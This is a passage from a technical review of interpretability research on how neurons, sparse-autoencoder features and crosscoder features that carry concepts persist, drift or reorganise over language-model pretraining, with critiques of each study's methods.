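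The average response also shrank while the loss stayed flat. In raw activation units, the response fell over training for 148 of the 169 constructs. Relative to each neuron's usual spread, it rose for 144, but only because that spread was shrinking too. A study that standardises activations separately at each checkpoint could therefore report that a concept is growing stronger when the response to it is getting weaker.

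### Neurons for facts in OLMo-7B

A study with a different method found even faster turnover. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, tested OLMo-7B on 906 items such as the capital of a country or the antonym of an adjective. They scored each MLP neuron *v* by how much its output raises the log-probability of the correct answer *w*:

*I*(*v*) = ln *p*(*w* | *x* + output of *v*) − ln *p*(*w* | *x*)

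where *x* is the residual stream. They then compared the top 1% of neurons at consecutive checkpoints. The Jaccard similarity peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of *J* share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their members, so these values mean that consecutive sets shared about 19% and then 9%. Random sets would share 1%.

The neurons still mattered while they were in the set. Removing the current top 1% lowered the model's score on these questions by 96% on average, although Wang and colleagues do not report the effect of removing a random set of the same size, or a noise level for their sets. The fall from 10.2% to 4.9% may partly reflect the wider spacing between later checkpoints, and Wilam's corrected rule shows how misleading uneven spacing can be.

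In OLMoE, the OLMo variant with parallel MLPs, the same measure reached 44.2% by the end of the run. Spacing can't explain why the two models diverged, since OLMoE's overlap rose over a stretch where OLMo-7B's fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, but OLMoE also trained on twice as many tokens and on a different mix of text, with more code and mathematics.

### Neurons that persist in GPT-2

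Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, appear to reach the opposite result. They compared five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds, at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training). They counted a neuron as universal if its activations over 5 million tokens had a correlation with those of some neuron in another seed at least 0.5 higher than a randomly rotated baseline.

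About 5% of neurons were universal, and over 80% of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Persistence was above 90% in the last two of the 12 layers and lowest in the middle layers, roughly layers 2 to 5. Zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the others, about 95% of the MLP neurons, changed the predictions very little. That result is surprising enough to need replication.

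These findings are compatible because they concern different properties of a neuron. Wilam and Wang and colleagues measure whether a neuron still ranks among the strongest for one concept, while Nandan and colleagues measure whether it still has a close counterpart in another network. A neuron could stay universal while many others overtake it on a concept, or even while its counterpart changes.

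Persistence also depends on which neurons are chosen. If training with two seeds produces nearly the same neuron, the data or the architecture probably favours it, so it is a good candidate for lasting. Such neurons are a small minority. Even if 5% of a carrier set consisted of universal neurons that never left, the rest of the set could be replaced completely. Wilam's data contain a hint of a stable minority, because neurons that belong to many constructs' carrier sets leave them least often, but the correlation is weak (−0.175). In the agreement circuit, most of the few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on the output also persisted while the leading head changed.

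### Why the neurons keep changing

At positions where the loss is flat, training on a construct should put little pressure on the neurons that carry it. The simplest explanation for why these neurons still change is gradient noise. Each batch of text gives a slightly different update, and some changes to the weights don't affect the loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*, and the correct answer requires *uv* = 1. The pairs (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼) are equally good. If a noisy update moves the weights off the curve *uv* = 1, later updates push them back, but nothing opposes movement along the curve, so the weights drift.

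Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) worked this out for a linear network in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*. The weights diffuse along the set of best solutions but only fluctuate across it. They also showed that the more often the network sees an input, the more slowly its representation drifts. This matches an observation in mice. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, daily exposure to an odour halves the drift in the response to it in the part of the brain that handles smell.

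OpenCoder does not fit this account well. Free diffusion at a constant learning rate should continue at a steady speed, but turnover kept slowing. Frequent constructs did not have more stable carriers either. The correlation between a construct's frequency and the share of its carriers kept had a median of −0.07 over 19 checkpoints. This test is limited because the frequencies come from public Python files, but OpenCoder trained on 607 programming languages.

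The weights also moved less than free diffusion implies. If every step moves a weight by about the learning rate *η* in an independent random direction, then after *D* steps it has moved about *η*√*D*. For OpenCoder's *η* of 0.0003, this gives 0.047 after 25,000 steps. In the one layer Wilam measured, weights moved about 65% of the predicted distance early in the run and 30% late in the run. Successive steps partly cancel, as if the weights were confined to a region that keeps getting smaller. The formula assumes an Adam-type optimiser. OpenCoder's developers have not confirmed that they used one, but the decline over time does not depend on the exact step size. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in mouse cortex does not fit a simple random walk either.

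Drift could instead have a direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, kept training an artificial network on a navigation task after it had reached high performance. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarises their view as a slow reorganisation towards sparser solutions. Such a process could slow as it nears its end, which fits OpenCoder better than free diffusion does. The shrinking responses fit too. The evidence for sparsity is less clear, because the share of the "for" response held by the top 5% of neurons rose from 0.47 to 0.54 by 84 billion tokens, then fell to 0.51.

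Another possibility is that new learning displaces old carriers. The model's corpus loss was still falling, so neurons may have been becoming carriers for other concepts. Some of Wilam's measurements are consistent with this. The share of neurons in no carrier set fell from 23% to 11%, and a construct's carrier set turned over slightly more when the other constructs' sets were growing (correlation 0.09). But turnover was not related to how quickly a layer filled up. Competition should also most affect the neurons that carry many constructs, but those were the most stable.

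Wilam finds most support for equivalent implementations, the idea that many sets of neurons can perform the same function and training moves among them. This explains why a new probe succeeds while the old set of neurons loses its effect, and why neurons return. Nothing in the data contradicts the idea, but it would be hard to contradict, because whenever a function survives a change of neurons, at least two sets must have worked. The idea explains why drift does no harm but not what drives it, so it complements the noise account.

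Two models differ on whether later layers must adapt to the drift. In *Stability through plasticity*, they need not, because drift is confined to weight changes that do not affect the readout. In the theoretical network of *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance stays good only because the readout weights keep realigning, and it deteriorates if they are frozen while the hidden layer drifts. Freezing OpenCoder's upper layers partway through training, while the lower ones continued to train, would help show which description fits a language model.

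Turnover slowed for all 169 constructs on the side branch, but the text changed at the moment the learning rate began to fall, so this run can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one.

### One author, one model, one run

All the evidence on the three timescales comes from one author's analysis of a single training run, using prompts and measurements the author designed. The results on loss and reliance come from 16 constructs. The prompts are synthetic Python with a median length of 55 tokens. The noise estimate captures only surface variation in them, because both versions of the prompts reuse the same eight basic code shapes per construct. Changing the mix of contexts moved a construct's scores by a median of 2.3 times the noise level. This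 affects claims about which neurons "really" carry a construct more than comparisons between checkpoints, which all received the same prompts.

The turnover is probably not specific to OpenCoder, since Wang and colleagues also found it in OLMo-7B with different prompts and a different score. The growing reliance and the returning neurons have no independent support. Wilam has confirmed that 166 of the 188 constructs built for the study are usable on Pythia 1.4B, but has not yet reported whether their carrier neurons change during training in that model.

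## Following features with sparse autoencoders

A concept can stay readable from a layer's activations while the neurons that encode it change, so following a concept through training may require a better unit than the neuron. Sparse autoencoders offer one by splitting the activations into a long list of features. But a researcher who trains a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint gets a separate list each time and has to work out which entries correspond.

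### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Take a layer with two neurons and three features that point along

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart, so any two have a cosine of −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, interference reduces their dot products to 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active at the same time. Each neuron responds to several features.

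A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *aᵢ*) and *x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, *wᵢ* and *aᵢ* are its encoder weights and threshold, *dᵢ* is its decoder direction, with length 1, and *b* is a constant vector. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary. Training minimises the average over many activations of

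*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, favours using few features. To reconstruct *x* = (1, 0), a single feature pointing along *x* needs a strength of 1, while two features at 45 degrees on either side need 0.71 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is *λ* for the single feature and 1.41*λ* for the pair, so training tends towards the single feature.

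Many recent autoencoders use a different method. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a TopK autoencoder, which fixes the sparsity directly by keeping only the *k* strongest features for each activation and setting the others to zero.

### The same feature under another number

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way, the autoencoder computes the same function, but feature 9 may become feature 20,000. Two autoencoders trained from different starting weights would therefore number their features differently even if they learned the same ones.

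*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used separate dictionaries of 32,768 features for six checkpoints of a 1.8B model, from step 10 to step 988,240. Such dictionaries can show what kinds of feature exist at each checkpoint, but not whether a particular feature from an earlier checkpoint is still there at the end. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also used autoencoders at different checkpoints, to find when particular concepts emerge, and found clear thresholds. But the presence of a concept is harder to interpret than the persistence of one feature, because a new feature can replace the one that used to represent the concept.

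Applying one dictionary to every checkpoint would keep the feature numbering fixed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this on the matrix that turns Pythia 160M's activations into token scores, rather than on the activations themselves. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed the final matrix well but failed on early checkpoints. Thirty-two dictionaries, one per checkpoint, reconstructed their own matrices but needed many more active features and shared no numbering.

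### Matching by direction or by activity

The most common solution is to train the dictionaries separately and match their features afterwards. Researchers compare each feature's decoder direction in dictionary A with every decoder direction in dictionary B, and accept the best match if the cosine is at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). A stricter version uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine, so two features in A can't match the same feature in B.

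Decoder directions are usually better than encoder weights for following features, as *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* explains, because the encoder weights also adapt to interference from other features.

In *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week course project from 2024, Inglis found that features could be matched across checkpoints of Pythia 70M and that simpler features appeared earlier in training than complex ones. Li and colleagues similarly found that Pythia learns the statistics of short phrases early. The number of matches is harder to interpret because it depends on how often features in two dictionaries would match if the model had not changed.

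Matching by direction also assumes that the layer's axes have stayed in place. If the layer turns by 90 degrees, as in the earlier example, every feature keeps its meaning but has a cosine of 0 with its old direction, so no feature would match. Matching by activity avoids this problem by running both checkpoints on the same text and pairing the features whose strengths rise and fall together. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (2024) uses such correlations to match features between different language models, whose directions aren't comparable. A match by activity shows only that both checkpoints distinguish the same inputs, whereas a match by direction shows that the direction lasted. The ITDA dictionaries described earlier need no matching because their labels are comparable across checkpoints.

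### Starting each autoencoder from the last

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAE-Track, a method designed to keep each feature's number the same throughout training. It trains an autoencoder from random weights on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one's weights. Feature 30,867 in one dictionary therefore develops from feature 30,867 in the previous one.

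The method relies on activations changing gradually. They prove that one training step moves the activations by less than *ε* if the learning rate is below *ε*/(*LG*), where *G* limits the size of the gradient and *L* limits how strongly the activations respond to the weights. The guarantee is weaker between checkpoints. For Pythia 410M, they used the first 33 checkpoints and then every fifth one, so the later checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart and the bound between them is 5,000 times larger.

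The method takes little compute. The first autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. The final autoencoder had similar reconstruction error and sparsity to one trained in the ordinary way on the last checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. One concept-level feature responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()", a piece of code that checks a user's permissions. Token-level features were there from the untrained network onwards, while concept-level features formed gradually. To describe individual histories, they took 256 randomly chosen features and read the texts that activated each one most strongly at different checkpoints. They found three patterns:

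| Pattern | Untrained network | Steps 5,000–11,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Shifting, to a concept | names starting with "Catal-" | "Catalan", "Louisiana", "Louis" | Spanish first names such as "Luis" and "Fernando" |
| Shifting, to a token | "ignorance" | "Function" in code, "graisse" in French | "Function" in code |
| Grouping | "infrastructure", "Kim" and other unrelated words | "compelling" among other words | "compelling", "credible" |

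The examples come from Xu and colleagues' study of the residual stream before layer 4 of Pythia 410M. The proportions of the three patterns depend on how a person interpreted each feature. With a sample of 256, each proportion also has a margin of error of up to about 6 percentage points.

The "shifting" features show the difficulty with identifying a feature by a fixed number. Feature 40,671 changed from "ignorance" to "Function", which is more naturally read as one feature replacing another than as a single feature changing its meaning. On that reading, either the model stopped giving "ignorance" a prominent direction or the autoencoder stopped using that dictionary entry for it. SAE-Track can't distinguish these cases, and it doesn't show whether another entry came to represent "ignorance". Xu and colleagues accept that strict tracking isn't feasible and describe their method as a tool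 for study.

### When a feature forms

To date the formation of a feature without relying on someone's reading, Xu and colleagues defined a progress measure. For each feature of the final checkpoint, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most, then ran the same inputs through every earlier checkpoint:

*M* = (average cosine between the 25 activation vectors) − (average cosine between random activation vectors)

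If the 25 vectors have an average cosine of 0.8 and random ones 0.3, *M* is 0.5. Token-level features scored high from the start. Concept-level features started low, rose gradually and levelled off. Features based on word forms, such as "utilize" and "utilized", fell in between. The pattern also appeared in Pythia 160M and 1.4B, in deeper layers of Pythia 410M and in two GPT-2 models. In the smaller GPT-2 model, however, all activation vectors briefly became almost parallel early in training. Random vectors then had a cosine near 1, so *M* fell to about 0 and the tracking was disrupted.

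This is probably the most reliable result in the study, because *M* compares the model's own activations and needs an autoencoder only at the final checkpoint. But *M* can't detect early features that later vanished, because it starts from the features that exist at the end. Yin and Steinhardt's curves for attention heads had the same limitation.

Token-level features that appear early are weak evidence of learning. An untrained transformer gives similar activations to the same token in similar contexts, so an autoencoder finds a cluster for "century" even before training. *Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching* raises the related concern that single-token features from a random network may reflect the text more than the model. A token-level feature that lasts from step 0 to the end of training may persist only because the token is still in the input.

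### Directions that drift after the meaning has settled

Xu and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction at every checkpoint and its final direction. At first the similarities varied widely and were mostly low. They rose quickly while concept-level features were forming, then levelled off close to 1. The directions fully stabilised only late in training.

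They counted a feature as formed once it acquired the meaning it kept until the end of training. Its direction often kept changing noticeably after that. Wilam found the same kind of separation between a construct's readability and its neurons, but here it is between a feature's meaning and its direction. Matching features by direction can therefore underestimate persistence, because a feature may keep its meaning while its direction turns more than 46 degrees.

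Some of this drift may come from the autoencoder. For Pythia 410M, the autoencoder trains on about 800 million more tokens after the first checkpoint, and its directions could move even if the language model were frozen. A simple control would be to keep training one autoencoder on a single checkpoint for the same number of tokens and measure how far its directions move.

Starting from the previous dictionary can also cause the opposite error. An autoencoder trained on only 15 million new tokens may keep an old direction because it has had little time to find a better one. Early features might also fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. To address this, Xu and colleagues ran the method backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first. The features formed and aligned in much the same way, so the convergence doesn't depend on the forward order.

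This control is useful but incomplete, because each autoencoder in the backward chain also starts from its neighbour, which builds continuity into both chains. The chains could also have similar average curves but different dictionaries. A stricter test would match the forward and backward dictionaries feature by feature at a checkpoint in the middle of training. If feature identities come from the language model, the two dictionaries should largely agree.

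*Mechanistic Permutability* matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models using only the autoencoders' weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report learning from the team behind those autoencoders that all of them had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on it.

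### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features, although the language model was identical.

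Training more autoencoders with different seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so features differ greatly in how reliably autoencoders find them.

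The 2026 studies measured this for individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Many features recurred in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds on Pythia 70M, the model Inglis studied.

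| Study | Language model | Features in dictionary (active at once) | Condition for counting as the same | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder agree, one other seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder agree, one other seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 (64) | decoder only, average over 95 other seeds | about 75% |
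| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 (64) | decoder only, both other seeds | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 (256) | decoder only, both other seeds | 3% |

The shares aren't directly comparable because the models, layers and rules differ. Larger dictionaries and more active features lower the overlap, while longer training raises it. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty are more consistent than TopK ones. In the last row, most of the dictionary hardly fired, but even among the features that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable.

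An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well long before its features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched strictly, rising to 29% with 50 million. Unlike SAE-Track's autoencoders, these didn't start from a trained dictionary, so the figures don't transfer directly to SAE-Track's updates of 5 to 15 million tokens. They do show that similar reconstruction error, which Xu and colleagues used to check their final autoencoder, is weak evidence that two autoencoders found the same features.

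### Why an unmatched feature may still be there

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the autoencoder's loss, which has many local minima, so training from different starting points can end in different ones. The original paper on the method, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), had already found a hint that no single decomposition is correct. Accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as the sparsity penalty changed, without a bend that would mark a natural number of features.

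Unmatched features can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose examined one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model could use that description to predict the feature's activity with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to word fragments.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, that features that rarely recur individually still lie in a region of activation space that does recur. Suppose a model uses three perpendicular directions for closely related properties. One autoencoder may learn exactly those three, while another learns a feature midway between them, which has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. At the 0.7 threshold, the midway feature has no match, although it lies in the same region.

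The unstable features in GPT-2 were also active less often, on about 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them affected reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The matching rate may therefore understate how often the most important features persist.

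### Seed agreement as a ceiling

If two dictionaries trained independently on the same checkpoint share 42% of their features, then 42% is also the most overlap to expect between dictionaries for two different checkpoints, even if the model did not change between them. Suppose a researcher matches a dictionary from 5% of the way through pretraining with one from the end and finds that 30% of the features recur. Relative to the 42% ceiling, about 71% (30/42) of the early features survived, so it would be wrong to report that 70% vanished.

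That correction assumes that the features an autoencoder finds reliably are no more likely to last than the others. This may well be false, since frequent, influential features are easier to find and could also be more durable. The ceiling can also differ between checkpoints, so a careful researcher would train autoencoders with at least two seeds at each checkpoint being compared.

Tracking individual features requires fewer assumptions. The researcher trains several autoencoders on the early checkpoint, keeps the features that appear in nearly all of them, and looks for those features in several dictionaries for the late checkpoint. If a feature is missing from one late dictionary, that autoencoder may have failed to learn it. If it is missing from all of them, the direction is probably gone, and comparing activity on the same text can then show whether the feature still exists in a different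 direction. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from features that recurred across seeds, with almost no loss in reconstruction, so building one such dictionary per checkpoint might be practical.

Finding a match between two dictionaries is much better evidence than failing to find one. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7, so matches rarely arise by chance in 512 dimensions. Matched features also had a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations on the same text, while the second-best candidates had almost no correlation. A match between dictionaries trained separately on an early and a late checkpoint is therefore good evidence that a direction lasted, though not that the model still uses it.

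For SAE-Track, agreement between seeds does not limit agreement between checkpoints in the same way, because each dictionary inherits its features from the previous one and can match it almost perfectly. Running the whole chain from several seeds would test whether a feature's history recurs when the first autoencoder starts differently, but it would mean repeating the compute-intensive training of the first dictionary for each seed. *Crosscoding Through Time* instead trains one dictionary on several checkpoints at once, so that features have the same numbering across them.

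## Following features with crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints, so researchers don't have to match features across checkpoints afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a note they describe as preliminary. Other groups have since used it to follow features through pretraining.

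### One strength, one direction per checkpoint

To train a crosscoder, a researcher runs the same text through every chosen checkpoint and records the activations at one layer. If *xₜ* is the activation vector for a token at checkpoint *t*, the crosscoder computes

*fᵢ* = max(0, Σₜ *wᵢₜ* · *xₜ* + *aᵢ*) and *x̂ₜ* = *bₜ* + Σᵢ *fᵢdᵢₜ*

Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights *wᵢₜ*, decoder vector *dᵢₜ* and constant *bₜ*, but feature *i* has a single strength *fᵢ* for all the checkpoints. In its basic form, the loss for one token is

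*L* = Σₜ ‖*xₜ* − *x̂ₜ*‖² + *λ* Σₜ Σᵢ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢₜ*‖

The decoder vectors of the autoencoder described earlier all had length 1. In a crosscoder, their length can vary, and researchers read the norm ‖*dᵢₜ*‖ as the strength of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. The penalty includes this norm because training could otherwise make *fᵢ* tiny and *dᵢₜ* long, which would avoid the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

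A simple example shows how the penalty pushes the decoder norm to zero where a feature is absent. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and, at some checkpoint, adds a vector of length *s* to the activation. If the decoder vector points the right way and has length *d*, the feature contributes (*s* − *d*)² + *λd* to the loss at that checkpoint. The best length is *s* − *λ*/2, or 0 if that is negative. Let *λ* be 1. If *s* is 2, the best length is 1.5, which gives a loss of 1.75, compared with 4 for a length of 0. If the feature is absent, chance correlations in the data may still make *s* appear to be 0.1. A decoder vector of that length gives a loss of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a length of 0, so the norm goes to 0.

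### A wave of new features near step 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, taking all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from later. Their dictionaries had up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one. A dictionary shared across checkpoints explained about as much variance at each checkpoint as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone.

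Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features exist in the untrained network and respond to specific tokens. Their decoder norms drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then decline gradually. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points. Most features in the lowest two layers of Pythia 160M were initialisation features.

Feature directions also changed near step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then turned more slowly, and the final directions were still noticeably similar to those just after step 1,000. A steering vector built at step 512 would therefore probably fail on the finished model, while one built at step 2,000 might still partly work.

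Some of the apparent rotation in the sharp turn may only reflect the absence of features early in training. Ge and colleagues plot how far each emergent feature's decoder vector at one checkpoint projects onto its vector at another. A projection is small if the angle is large, but also if the vector is short, and emergent features have short vectors before step 1,000. However, they started every checkpoint's decoder from the same directions, which biases the crosscoder towards agreement between checkpoints rather than towards a turn.

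Ge and colleagues think that before step 1,000 the model mainly learns how often each token occurs and which token tends to follow which. Its predictions quickly came to match both kinds of frequency, at a time when few new features were forming. They also measured how much room each feature has to itself:

*Dᵢ* = ‖*dᵢ*‖⁴ / Σⱼ (*dᵢ* · *dⱼ*)²

The sum includes feature *i* itself. For the three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier superposition example, each *D* is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.67, so the total is 2, the number of neurons. In Pythia, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the layer's width in the largest dictionary for the 160M model. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model compresses its initialisation features to make room for the emergent ones.

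### The output matrix reorganises at the same time

The unembedding matrix, which produces a model's token scores, has one row per token. *Learning to Read Out* applies a crosscoder to these rows at 32 checkpoints. The method needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary.

The researchers combined six measures of change, such as changes in decoder norm and rotation of directions, to find when they coincided most. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, this was between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the run. When they shifted the measures in time independently, few of the shifted versions produced as strong a peak (*p* = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). The rows also became more organised by meaning. At the start of training in Pythia 160M, probes on the rows could not detect categories such as animal nouns, but by step 1,000 they could detect all 35 categories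 tested.

The turning point occurs at a similar time in a middle layer and in the output matrix, so it is less likely to be an artifact of one particular crosscoder. The exact step is uncertain because Pythia has no published checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. It may also occur at a different step in other models. In OLMo-2 7B, the measures peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, and the peak was not clearly above chance (*p* = 0.12).

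The learning rate is one possible cause, because Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, within the period of greatest change. To test this, the researchers trained four models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Halving the warmup did not change when the typical feature of the output matrix peaked, but changing only that matrix's learning rate did. The typical peak came at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate. Final losses differed by less than 0.06 nats. These tests cover only the output matrix of very small models, so they can't explain the turn in Pythia's middle layers.

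The delay in the output matrix also affects how researchers date other structure. At step 512, a probe on Pythia 6.9B's last activation classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, yet the model chose the right verb no more often than chance. The 1B model had a similar gap. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia could not do subject-verb agreement at step 512, but they measured its outputs, so the information may already have been present.

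### What "most features persist" counts

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. Most emergent features were above this threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints.

This result is stronger than it sounds, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 512 steps. A feature that appears at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so it has to be present at at least 20 of them to exceed 60%. But a feature can also have a short lifetime without fading. One that appears at step 47,000 and lasts to the end is present at only eight checkpoints, or 25%, although those eight cover two thirds of the run.

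The threshold for counting a feature as present is also a choice. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, a feature fires at a checkpoint only if its activation multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned cutoff. This leaves absent features with small positive norms, so the threshold must be above 0. If the 0.3 threshold applies to norms rescaled to a maximum of 1, as in their plots, a feature can lose two thirds of its peak norm and still count as present.

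Results also depend on which checkpoints the dictionary is trained on. In *Learning to Read Out*, 24% of features in the main dictionary for Pythia 1B were classified as peaking early and then decaying, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary trained only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards. A dictionary that has to reconstruct near-random early checkpoints will use some of its entries for them, and those entries then appear as features that vanish.

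The shared strength *fᵢ* also makes some features look more persistent than they are. Because the encoder adds up evidence from all the checkpoints, it can detect a feature from the late activations alone. The early decoder vector then records how the early activations differ, on average, when the late feature fires. For example, a feature for magazines might form late and fire mostly on a few tokens such as "Review". An untrained network already gives those tokens distinctive activations, so the crosscoder may show the magazine feature as weakly present at step 0.

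To test whether decoder norms can be trusted, Ge and colleagues trained probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when each feature fires. The probes' error was lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence that the norm tracks how easily a feature can be read from the activations at each checkpoint. But the crosscoder supplied the labels for the probes, so the test can't show whether the crosscoder chose the right features to follow.

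A falling decoder norm matters more for a feature that overlaps with others in its layer. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) study networks that learn one task after another. They call the shortening of a feature's vector "fading" and measure the feature's capacity with the same formula as *Dᵢ*. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 each have a capacity of 0.8. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. A feature that overlaps with no others keeps a capacity of 1 however short it gets, until it disappears.

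### Simple features come first, with many exceptions

To test whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts). Features with higher ratings tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in peak time. Many features departed from this trend, with complex ones peaking early or simple ones peaking late.

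They also used fixed rules to pick out three kinds of feature in Pythia 6.9B.

| Kind of feature | Fires on | Number found | Mostly appears at steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | any token that follows a particular token | 230 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction | a repeated token, where it helps predict what followed last time | 827 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | many tokens within one kind of text | 822 | 10,000–100,000 |

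The order fits the induction mechanism, which needs information about the previous token. But the timing is odd, since Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in Pythia by about step 1,000. Later induction features may represent more specialised kinds of repetition. The crosscoder may also have split one lasting feature into several successive ones, as Ge and colleagues observed for repeated text in the 160M model.

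They then tested which features the model uses for subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Using gradients, much as circuit-finding methods do, they scored each feature by how much the change in its strength between the correct sentence and a corrupted one affected the choice of verb. Features for plural nouns became important first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, became important later, and three of these were each the strongest contributor at different times.

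In agreement and induction tasks, removing a few tens of the top features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it. In the indirect-object task, removing the top features also hurt performance, but keeping only them did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that this task depends on interactions among many features. They analysed only one layer, so the missing parts could also be in other layers.

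### Features that matter for grammar

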